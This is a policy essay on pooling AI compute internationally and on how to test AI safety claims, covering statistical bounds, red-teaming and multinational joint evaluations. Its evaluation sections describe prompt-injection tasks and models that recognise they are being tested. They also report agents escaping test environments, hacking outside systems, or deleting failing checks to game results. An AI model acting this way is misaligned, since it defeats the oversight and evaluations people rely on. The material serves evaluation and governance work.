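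This safety reduces the user's privacy and independence. The operator of a hosted model can normally read what users send to it. A health ministry may have to put patient records on foreign machines, and an operator can learn from a defence ministry's questions alone which weaknesses worry it. Renting bare hardware and running one's own model on it exposes less, though the operator still controls the machine. Some chips encrypt data while they process it, which helps, but the user then has to trust the chip's maker. The provider can also change the model or end the service, so a prudent member would keep an older open model on its own machines, good enough to keep essential services running at a lower standard for a few months.

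The state where a data centre stands has a cruder power, since it can cut the electricity, seize the machines or order the operator to block a user. The best available model for limiting that power is the fuel bank's host agreement, reproduced in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). It makes the uranium the IAEA's property and protects it from search, confiscation and interference by Kazakh officials, courts or lawmakers. Kazakhstan may not obstruct the uranium's movement. In an emergency, Kazakh authorities may enter the store without asking permission, but the plant's operator must record and report the visit. If public services such as electricity fail, the bank gets the same priority as Kazakhstan's most important government institutions.

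A data centre agreement could adopt nearly all of these clauses, but they would protect computing less well than they protect uranium. Uranium held up for a week is still there afterwards, but a member that loses its computing for a week during a cyberattack goes without it when it is needed. A host could also slow the service and blame a technical fault. The practical protection is to spread the chips so that no state hosts, and can switch off, more than a third of them. A EuroHPC rule also helps to spread hardware, by making a state that already hosts one of its larger machines wait at least five years before bidding for another new one.

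### The uranium bank

The reserve consists of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for about one full load of a typical large reactor. It is held at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, and the IAEA opened it in October 2019. Nuclear Engineering International lists the voluntary pledges that funded it: $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American charity), $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The IAEA expected the initial $150 million to cover costs until 2036, so the reserve does not depend on a yearly budget vote.

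A state can buy from the bank only if its supply has broken down and neither the market nor another government can replace it. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. The IAEA must have concluded that the state has not diverted declared material, and its board must have no open question about the state's compliance. The IAEA's Director General then decides whether to approve the sale. The buyer pays the market price, which goes towards refilling the stock, and promises to use the fuel only for civilian power and not to enrich it further.

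Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* attributes these mild conditions to developing countries' fear that fuel guarantees were a first step towards restricting their right to enrich uranium. In a related British scheme, the IAEA's board dropped a requirement that buyers accept additional inspections. Supporters of non-proliferation had little reason to object, because turning a state away from the bank gave it a motive to build its own enrichment plant. The same reasoning seems to apply to the less dangerous parts of an AI pool, where tough entry conditions would mainly drive states to build or buy elsewhere.

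Nobody appears to have used the bank, as the plant has reported no requests since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That does not necessarily make the bank a failure, since insurance can be worth having even if nobody claims on it. It is hard to tell whether the bank has persuaded any state to do without enrichment, and Harvey expected it to have no influence on a state that wanted the technology for prestige or weapons.

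An AI pool differs from the fuel bank in several ways. An idle AI pool would waste resources, because chips lose value quickly and unused computing time cannot be stored. Reactors need a predictable amount of fuel, so the fuel bank has never had to choose between two applicants, but demand for computing has no obvious limit. The bank also relies on experienced inspectors' findings that a state has kept its promises, and no body issues equivalent findings for AI.

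### Stolen weights

Remote access protects weights only if nobody can steal the file. A theft is easy to miss because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the operator limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 18 days, leaving a chance to detect the theft. Most users would not notice the limit because text answers are small, but members who move large datasets would need a separate connection.

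A limit of this kind does not stop an insider from copying data to a hard drive, and a pool that includes rivals would have more insiders who might do so. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure, and that joint testing for weapons knowledge could leak secrets. They find that research on verification methods and shared protocols is better suited to cooperation between rivals. A member's private weights should therefore probably never be kept on machines that a rival operates or maintains.

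### Who may apply

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, according to demonstrated risk instead of a general preference for openness or secrecy. A pool could apply the same idea to everything it holds:

| Tier | What users get | Who may apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Public datasets, testing software, narrow models with little potential for harm | Anyone | The licence |
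| Hosted | Answers from general-purpose models over a network | Named institutions in member states | Quotas, filters, logs |
| Compute | Chip-hours for training and research | Approved projects | Agreed purpose, no passing hours to others |
| Secure | Private weights, sensitive test results | Vetted assessors | Work on site, no copies leave |

EuroHPC's rules cover roughly the compute tier. Its common share is open to researchers, public bodies and companies in EU states and associated countries, and its board can admit others. According to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, applicants choose a type of access to suit their project's stage, from brief trials to very large runs. Outside experts review the proposals. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the Union's hours, which is 10% of all hours on a machine where the Union holds half.

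A global pool could not choose its users so freely, because American export law restricts whom it can serve wherever its machines are. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre in any country that will supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A pool of 10,000 H100s would therefore exceed the threshold if it gave Chinese companies more than 7.5% of its capacity.

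The rule counts linked data centres together and covers changes of use. If a pool bought its chips to serve friendly members and later admitted a large Chinese company, the pool would then need a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule is meant to stop customers from lawfully avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting computing abroad.

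It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Several of these countries would be natural hosts for a pool meant to serve poorer states. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a pool with American backing might get its licences. The details may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

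Direct sales to China come under a separate policy. In January 2026 the US government began to review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that on 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

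Chinese law raises different obstacles. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models and, according to Özcan and colleagues, focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A pooled model open to the Chinese public would presumably have to meet the content rules. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, data that the authorities class as important must pass a security assessment before leaving the country, which might stop a Chinese data centre from sending its usage logs abroad. China also has a list of technologies that need permission for export, and added some AI techniques to it in 2020.

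A pool that included both powers could more easily begin with money, testing tools and ordinary data, which these controls mostly do not cover. If it shared computing power, each side would probably keep its own chips in its own data centres. Tao quotes Chinese analysts who expect the controls to speed up a move to Chinese-made chips, so members might have to adapt their software to two kinds of hardware.

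### Ranking requests

In this example, the 10,000-chip pool sets aside 11 million of its 61 million chip-hours a year for assessors and emergencies, leaving 50 million. State A supplied 60% of the chips, B 30% and C 10%. They ask for 24, 20 and 36 million chip-hours, or 80 million in all. The table shows how many million chip-hours each would receive under four rules.

| State | Request | By contribution | By need | By urgency | Half contribution, half need |
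|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| B | 20 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 13.2 |
| C | 36 | 6.5 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.7 |

Under the contribution rule, A is entitled to 30 million hours but wants only 24 million. The other 6 million go to B and C in proportion to their contributions, three to one. C gets 18% of what it asked for, although it may well have the fewest alternatives.

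The need column uses the size of a request as the measure of need, so every state gets 62.5% of what it asks for. A state can therefore gain by asking for more than it needs. If C doubled its request to 72 million hours, its share would rise from 22.5 to 31 million hours and the others would get less. An outside measure, such as how much computing capacity a country already has, is harder to manipulate, but estimates are poor for the countries with the most reason to hide their capacity.

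For the urgency column, a panel has accepted 4 million of A's hours as urgent, 18 million of B's (its hospitals are under cyberattack) and 8 million of C's (it is tracking an outbreak). The pool allocates those 30 million first and divides the remaining 20 million according to contributions. B gets everything it wanted. The danger is that members will call every request urgent, and the label will no longer help the pool set priorities. One remedy would be to treat urgent hours as a loan against next year's share. C would then have to give back the roughly 4 million hours it received beyond what its contribution earned. This would discourage exaggeration, though it would be hard on a poor state with several emergencies in a row.

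The rule in the last column is closest to EuroHPC's. It allocates half the hours according to contributions and the other half according to requests still unmet. EuroHPC uses expert review for its common half, which is probably less vulnerable to inflated requests because reviewers ask what the hours are for. Of the four rules, the last looks like the best starting point, with real emergencies drawing on the reserve instead of displacing other work.

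A might still not want to join. Its own chips produce about 37 million hours a year, enough to meet its whole request with 13 million left over. None of the four rules gives it more than that. It has a reason to pool its chips only if its demand has peaks that its own chips cannot cover, or if it wants something other than hours, such as other members' acceptance of its test results.

The comparison with EuroHPC is also weakest on urgent access. EuroHPC's director can grant direct access at the EU's request for health or climate emergencies, crisis management, or security and defence, so one political authority decides what counts as urgent. In a pool of rivals, one member might be attacking another, and both would call it an emergency. EuroHPC members can also take hosting disputes to the EU's Court of Justice, whereas a global pool would have no court that every member already obeys.

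### Barred uses and logs

EuroHPC machines are mainly for civilian work, apart from the defence exception. The fuel bank can bar further enrichment because enrichment is a distinct physical process that inspectors know how to look for. Much dangerous use of AI involves no such process. A program that searches software for weaknesses can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. A pool would do better to bar specific activities, such as designing weapons, selecting military targets, breaking into other people's networks and reselling computing hours, than to ban "military use" in general.

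The operator needs records to enforce these rules. EuroHPC's hosts keep certified accounts of users' time and submit them once a year. EuroHPC JU also asks users to file a report when their allocation ends, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Annual records suit scientific projects but would not catch misuse that lasts only a few hours. A pool could continuously log who used which model or how many chips, and for how long. It could keep the content of requests sealed unless a trigger agreed in advance allows someone to read it. Whether rivals would believe the logs depends on verification.

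Distillation is the strongest argument for such logs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Its model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities without the developer having access to the weights. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI among them. The agencies said the practice had begun by late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. They described companies that sent requests through several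 channels to get around access limits, and teams of developers that shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common technique, points out that American firms have distilled Chinese models too, and threatens countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The fuller statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also objects to American companies' user terms that exclude whole regions. The charge of double standards is only partly convincing, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, whereas the American complaint is about companies getting around a ban on access. The exchange did not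 settle how much copying took place. The best evidence would be the American providers' own request logs, which China has no reason to trust.

Opinions differ on how much distillation matters. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead" of them. AP reports that China's foreign ministry credits the country's progress to its own technological self-reliance. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation together could widen the American lead through 2027, but this claim does not separate the two effects.

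The dispute shows that a pool needs more than a quota on each account. If copying a useful ability took 10 million answers, one account with a limit of 10,000 a day would need almost three years, but a thousand such accounts could do it in a day. The quota has to apply to the organisation behind the accounts, much as the American chip rule applies to the parent company. The operator must then find out who its users really are, which further reduces their privacy.

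### Leaving and suspension

Britain's departure from the EU is a useful precedent for how to treat a member that leaves. According to EuroHPC's access page, British users remain eligible, in line with the withdrawal agreement, to use the supercomputers that the EU's earlier research budget helped to fund. An AI pool could likewise let a departing member keep using hardware it helped buy, until that hardware wears out.

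The fuel bank's host agreement with Kazakhstan runs for ten years from 31 January 2017 and renews automatically unless either side gives a year's notice before the term ends. If one side commits a serious breach, the other can end the agreement after a year, and arbitrators settle any dispute. If a breach by Kazakhstan forces the bank to leave the country, Kazakhstan pays for the move. An AI pool would need similar terms for its largest contributor. If A left and took its chips, the pool would lose 37 million of its 61 million chip-hours a year, and replacing them at $2 an hour would cost about $74 million a year. A year's notice would at least give the remaining members one budget cycle to find the money.

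A departing member could promise to delete the weights and data it had copied, but nobody could prove that it had. The hosted and compute tiers should therefore hold most of what the other members would want back after a dispute.

Suspension is more dangerous than departure, because a majority could use it to punish a member over an unrelated dispute. The pool should therefore set the criteria for suspension before any dispute arises. Penalties should increase in steps, from a freeze on new requests to closed accounts, with hospitals and other essential services losing access last. The pool's constitution should specify who votes on each step. Harvey's account of the British scheme suggests how a neutral finding could help. Under that scheme, the IAEA certifies that a buyer has met its obligations. A supplier that still refuses to deliver does not face a court, but it can be accused of acting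 for political reasons.

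## Testing whether an AI system does what is claimed for it

The fuel bank can rely on inspectors' findings, but an AI pool's assessors would have to produce their own. Each assessment would start from a provider's claim. The assessor would rewrite the claim so that evidence could show it to be false, state the conditions of use, choose the evidence and test the system. The assessor would then report the uncertainty, a graded finding, an expiry date and the changes that would require a retest. The example here is a provider's claim that its model refuses to help anyone attack the control systems of an electricity network.

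### Rewriting the claim

A provider's claim that its model refuses to help with attacks is hard to disprove if the claim doesn't define refusal or say how many exceptions are allowed. The provider could argue that a model refused even if it warned the user about the law and then explained half of the attack, and could call any worse answer a rare exception.

A version of the claim that a test could disprove might be that the model gives material help less than 1% of the time when a member of the public, using the provider's hosted service, asks in any of the six official UN languages for help breaking into an electricity network's control systems. "Material help" means that at least two of three specialists think the answer would save a competent programmer a day's work, even if it comes with warnings. The 1% is only for illustration, and a government responsible for a grid would probably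 want a much lower figure.

A model could also pass by refusing every question about electricity networks, including questions from the engineers who defend them. So the claim also needs to cover usefulness, for instance that the model answers at least 90% of these engineers' ordinary questions.

The conditions of use include the model's version, its safeguards, the tools it can operate (such as a web browser) and the company that hosts it. The host matters because the same model can have noticeably different abilities when two companies run it with different settings, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. That paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Verifying that the public service runs the tested version is a separate problem.

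The conditions also limit what the finding covers. A finding about the hosted service is almost no evidence of what happens when people run published weights without the safeguards.

### Choosing the evidence and running the test

The obvious evidence is a record of how the model answers a large set of requests for help with the attack. The assessor should also run the model without safeguards on an isolated practice network to find out whether it can carry out the attack. If it can't, its refusals matter little for now, but they may matter a great deal after the next upgrade.

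The Network's guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It leaves out refusal tests and deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, so an assessor of the example claim would have to borrow its methods. The most useful is dividing the requests into separate sets. The assessor explores with two to five requests, uses 70–80% to refine the method, and keeps 20–30% for the reported result. The Network calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In a refusal test, refining means looking for wordings that get the most help from the model. If the final set were 25% of the total, 300 final requests would require 1,200 in all. But the Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a few hundred requests for refining may be enough however large the final set is.

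Specialists in each language should write the test requests, because a translation can miss what makes a request dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that the same answer may carry little risk in one place and be dangerous in another, partly because infrastructure differs. For example, instructions for one manufacturer's electricity network equipment may be useless in a country that does not have it.

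The assessor then writes down the plan, has a colleague approve it, and runs a small batch to catch faults before the full run. The assessor has to keep the full logs, including the reasoning of any AI model that grades the answers, because without them nobody can later settle a dispute about the result.

### How much a clean run supports

Suppose the model gives no material help in n independent requests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

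(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000. A model that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 requests without a failure only about one time in twenty.

Even a few failures raise the number of trials needed:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Trials needed for "below 0.1%" |
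|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 775 | about 7,750 |

The assessor has to choose the number of test requests, n, before testing starts. If the assessor sees a failure at request 290 and keeps testing until the figures look acceptable, the 95% bound no longer holds.

The trials also have to be independent. If an assistant produces 300 requests by rewording ten ideas thirty times each, the model may treat every rewording alike, and the evidence is then closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten clean trials only show that the rate is below about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is loose for small n.)

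Grading errors also weaken the result. If the grader misses 30% of harmful answers and finds none in 300 trials, the assessor can conclude only that the rate of harmful answers is below 1.4%, and would need about 430 such trials to lower that limit to 1%. Careful grading by people is slow. Three specialists who each read 3,000 answers, at five minutes an answer, would need 750 hours in total. An AI grader costs far less, but the Network found in joint tests that such graders are often wrong.

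### When attackers write the requests

The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for requests like those the assessor sampled. Ordinary users may send a similar mixture, but an attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it. For that attacker the failure rate may be close to 100%, even though the assessor correctly reported a rate below 0.1%. Even without such a search, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

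Resistance to attackers is better measured by the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. In red-teaming, the assessor gives skilled people a fixed time to defeat them and reports their skills, their access and how long they took. Suppose ten specialists each spend 40 hours on the electricity example and fail. If success came at a constant rate per hour, the same arithmetic would put the upper bound at 3/400, or one success every 133 hours. That gives little assurance against a state with a hundred such people, who would together put in 133 hours in about 80 minutes. The constant rate is also a crude assumption, since attackers learn from one another and a published method can cut the time to minutes.

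Red-teaming therefore supports a narrower claim than a random sample does, and its results go out of date sooner. A report should give the two results separately.

### The finding and its expiry date

A simple scale could have four grades: contradicted, not established, supported for ordinary use, and supported under attack. For example, a model might give no material help in 300 random requests, while a red team obtains a usable plan after 31 hours through a long conversation in Arabic. The claim that the model gives no such help would then be "supported for ordinary use", with a failure rate below 1%, and "contradicted" for skilled attackers. "Not established" matters when the assessor could not get enough access or run enough trials, because without that grade a weak test tends to count as a pass.

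Having a test finding expire after six months seems a reasonable start, although no established figure exists. The system should be retested sooner after a new model version, altered filters, new tools or languages, a move to another host, a published attack that works on similar models, or a serious incident. The provider should have to report the changes it makes, and hiding one should cancel the finding.

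Short expiry dates use up testing capacity. In the earlier example, the 10,000-chip pool reserves 11 million chip-hours a year for assessors and emergencies, enough for about 19 evaluation campaigns of the assumed size. If every system needed a campaign every six months, the reserve would cover nine systems and leave almost nothing for early retests. The pool could save capacity by giving narrow tools, such as a crop-disease model, expiry dates two or three years away.

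### The Network's joint tests

The International Network has run three joint exercises that bear on whether assessors in different countries get the same answer when they follow such a procedure on the same model.

The first took place in October and November 2024, when the group was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0). The results come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

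| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after correction | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from the institutes' software, which set different limits on the length of the model's answers and picked out the final answer in different ways. The institutes found this only by sharing code and logs. In reading comprehension, the American institute had the model reason step by step and spent more time on its instructions, and the model scored more than nine points higher than in the British test. All three institutes were on good terms and met every week, but between rivals the first mathematics scores might have looked like bad faith.

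The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it performed best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which examined this problem. Institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (using tricks to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the tests and native speakers checked the answers.

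On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, within about 10 to 15 points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

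Vij and colleagues also compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of people. The verdicts differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was that the AI grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. This is why the example claim counts material help "whatever warnings come with it".

People's judgements also depend on their surroundings. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid there. An international assessor would need to state whose law decides what counts as misuse.

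### Testing agents

In their third exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested agents equipped with software tools. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both.

In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In a third group the request was innocent but easy to handle carelessly. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average (33–57% depending on the language) and the smaller one in about 23% (14–35%). In the earlier exercise, which tested plain conversation,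 the best results were about 99%. Seah and colleagues caution that the models and topics differed, but think the lower rates may well show that agents are harder to make safe.

Most of the differences between languages are too small to trust. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. The larger model scored 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so chance could explain it. Using the same tasks in both languages may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the institutes ran each combination of language and model only once.

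In the Canadian team's tests with innocent users, both models scored as safer in Farsi than in English, and the gap was larger for the smaller model. The team suspected that the agents were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, because their tool calls failed more often and they left many harmful tasks half finished. If so, the models will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A test that measures refusals but not ability would miss this, and its findings could go out of date even if the safeguards stayed the same.

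In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other open models on 119 hacking puzzles, 40 from a hard set called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts per puzzle and then varied the settings:

- The choice of puzzle set affected success far more than anything else. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference.
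- Doubling the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), brought almost no extra successes.
- One model became less successful as its temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, went up. The statistical analysis identifies it as Model E, but the list of key findings names Model F, so another assessor would have to go back to the data.
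- Faults in the testing environment may have affected 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle the instructions named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four failed attempts out of ten.

On 45 of the 79 easier puzzles, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An assessor who ran each puzzle once could easily have recorded that the model cannot solve a puzzle it solves one time in three. A claim about dangerous abilities depends on whether any of the ten attempts succeeded, since a real attacker needs only one success.

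The Network has since turned to common methods. In February 2026 it published the practices its members agree on for automated tests, along with open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The longer guidance followed in July, alongside a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. They are also working on how to test whole systems, including filters and tools, instead of models alone. The electricity claim is about a whole system, so the guidance most relevant to it has not yet been published.

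### Models that notice the test

A test is evidence about a model's future behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In the third exercise's English tasks, the larger model showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation in at least two of the 156 tasks (about 1%), and the smaller model in at least five (about 3%). One agent invented a fake identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

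Here awareness of being tested made the model look worse than it might in real use, because it complied with a request it took for an exercise. A model could also refuse during tests and help afterwards. The Singaporean team that reviewed the Hindi tasks raised the possibility that attackers could get an agent to comply by persuading it that it is in a simulation.

These counts are minimums, because they include only cases where a model's written output mentioned that it might be in a test. According to the Network's guidance, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and measuring this unspoken awareness remains an open research problem. If the model recognised 60 of 300 clean trials as tests, only 240 would be evidence about ordinary use, and the bound would rise from 1% to 1.25%. If it recognised all of them, the clean run would provide no evidence about ordinary use. An assessor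 can make tests more realistic, for instance by copying the quirks of real software, and can report every sign of awareness alongside the result.

Some agents have cheated on tests. Over ten weeks in the summer of 2026, several agents were reported to have escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems to improve their results, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. Others have cheated in less dramatic ways, such as searching the internet for the answers or deleting the checks that a program fails. Assessors can cut off internet access and read the transcripts, but the escapes show that the isolation itself needs testing before anyone runs a hacking test inside it.

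### Worn-out tests and limited access

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. The Network thought this was probably true of the mathematics and reading questions in its first exercise. Llama's corrected mathematics scores ran from 94.8% to 96.4%, so most of what remained to measure was the difference between the testers. A benchmark can also be contaminated, meaning that a developer's training data includes the questions. The sign of contamination is a sharp fall in scores when the assessor switches to new questions of equal difficulty.

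The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 the US standards agency NIST opened a programme that tests models on hidden datasets and keeps the data out of model training. In October the company Scale AI and a NIST centre released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. About 30 leading models averaged 50% and the best reached about 67%, so the test is still hard enough to distinguish between them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models also answered most of the questions they had identified as possibly dual-use. This result is more worrying for a claim that a model refuses risky requests, because recognising the risk evidently did not lead the models to refuse.

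Keeping test questions secret prevents models from being trained on them, but it creates a problem for an international scheme. A state whose model fails cannot check whether the questions were fair unless it sees them, and then they are no longer secret.

Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The companies would have no editorial control over the published findings apart from limited redactions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That month, executives of six large companies, including these two, signed a broader document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and outside evaluators still have much less power than the companies and face possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test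 if an AI model is safe* (2026). The companies have often paid these evaluators for testing, and have hired staff away from them with higher pay and shares.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make such access credible. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should disclose what access they had. Disclosure seems the easiest condition to enforce and is very useful for the example claim, because an assessor who sees only the model's replies cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped the request. If the provider later removes the filter to save money, the finding may no longer hold.

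Even full access would not ensure that test results apply in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, expects the problem to grow as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation.

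Limits on what institutes may share also restrict testing. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share testing standards and software with the Network by default, but withhold results obtained before a model's release because leaks could lead companies to stop cooperating. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for material such as jailbreak methods and datasets on weapons. Under Thurnherr's proposal, most Network members would learn of a dangerous ability only after the model's public release.

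### Scores, pass marks and written cases

The report can take the form of a single score, a pass mark or a written case. A single score is easy to compare and easy to misread. The third exercise contains a good example. The Japanese team published pass rates for one model in English, first as people graded it and then as an AI grader did. Converting the percentages back into numbers of tasks gives this:

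| Type of task | Tasks | Passes, graded by people | Passes, graded by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for something harmful | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden harmful instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Innocent request, easy to handle carelessly | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All tasks | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The AI grader was too lenient with harmful users and much too strict about hidden instructions, but these errors cancelled out, so the overall score was 56% whether the AI or a person did the grading. Anyone who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the AI graded as well as a person. The French team, working on the same tasks, also found an overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret and recommended a separate rate for each type of task.

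A pass mark turns the score into a decision, which suits a pool that has to admit or reject a model. But the decision can depend on who runs the test. If the pass mark for reading comprehension in the first exercise had been 80, the American institute would have passed Llama and the other two institutes would have failed it.

Repeated submissions are another weakness. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If its provider can submit it ten times, with new requests each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 40%, and the provider can then publish only the success. Signs of this include results that cluster just above the pass mark and a model that passes but does badly on the next set of questions. The assessor can prevent it by registering every attempt in advance and publishing the failures too.

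A written case sets out an argument for the claim, with the evidence for each part and the known weaknesses. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil have long written safety cases of this kind. For the electricity example, the argument might be that the model refuses ordinary requests, that skilled attackers need many hours to get around the refusals, and that the provider notices people who keep trying and closes their accounts. The evidence would be the 300 trials, the red team's log, and a record of how quickly the provider closed the assessor's own test accounts. This form is best for assessing resistance to attackers because it does not reduce the evidence to one rate.

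The weakness of such a case is that its author, usually the provider, chooses what to include. A long document can look thorough even if every part of it depends on the same assumption, such as that the model did not recognise the tests. Two signs of this weakness are a single experiment cited in support of several arguments and an author who cannot name any result that would overturn the case. Two assessors may also grade the same case differently, which is awkward but useful because it shows where the argument depends on judgement. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators publish such disagreements. A pool could go further and pay a second assessor to write the case against the claim.

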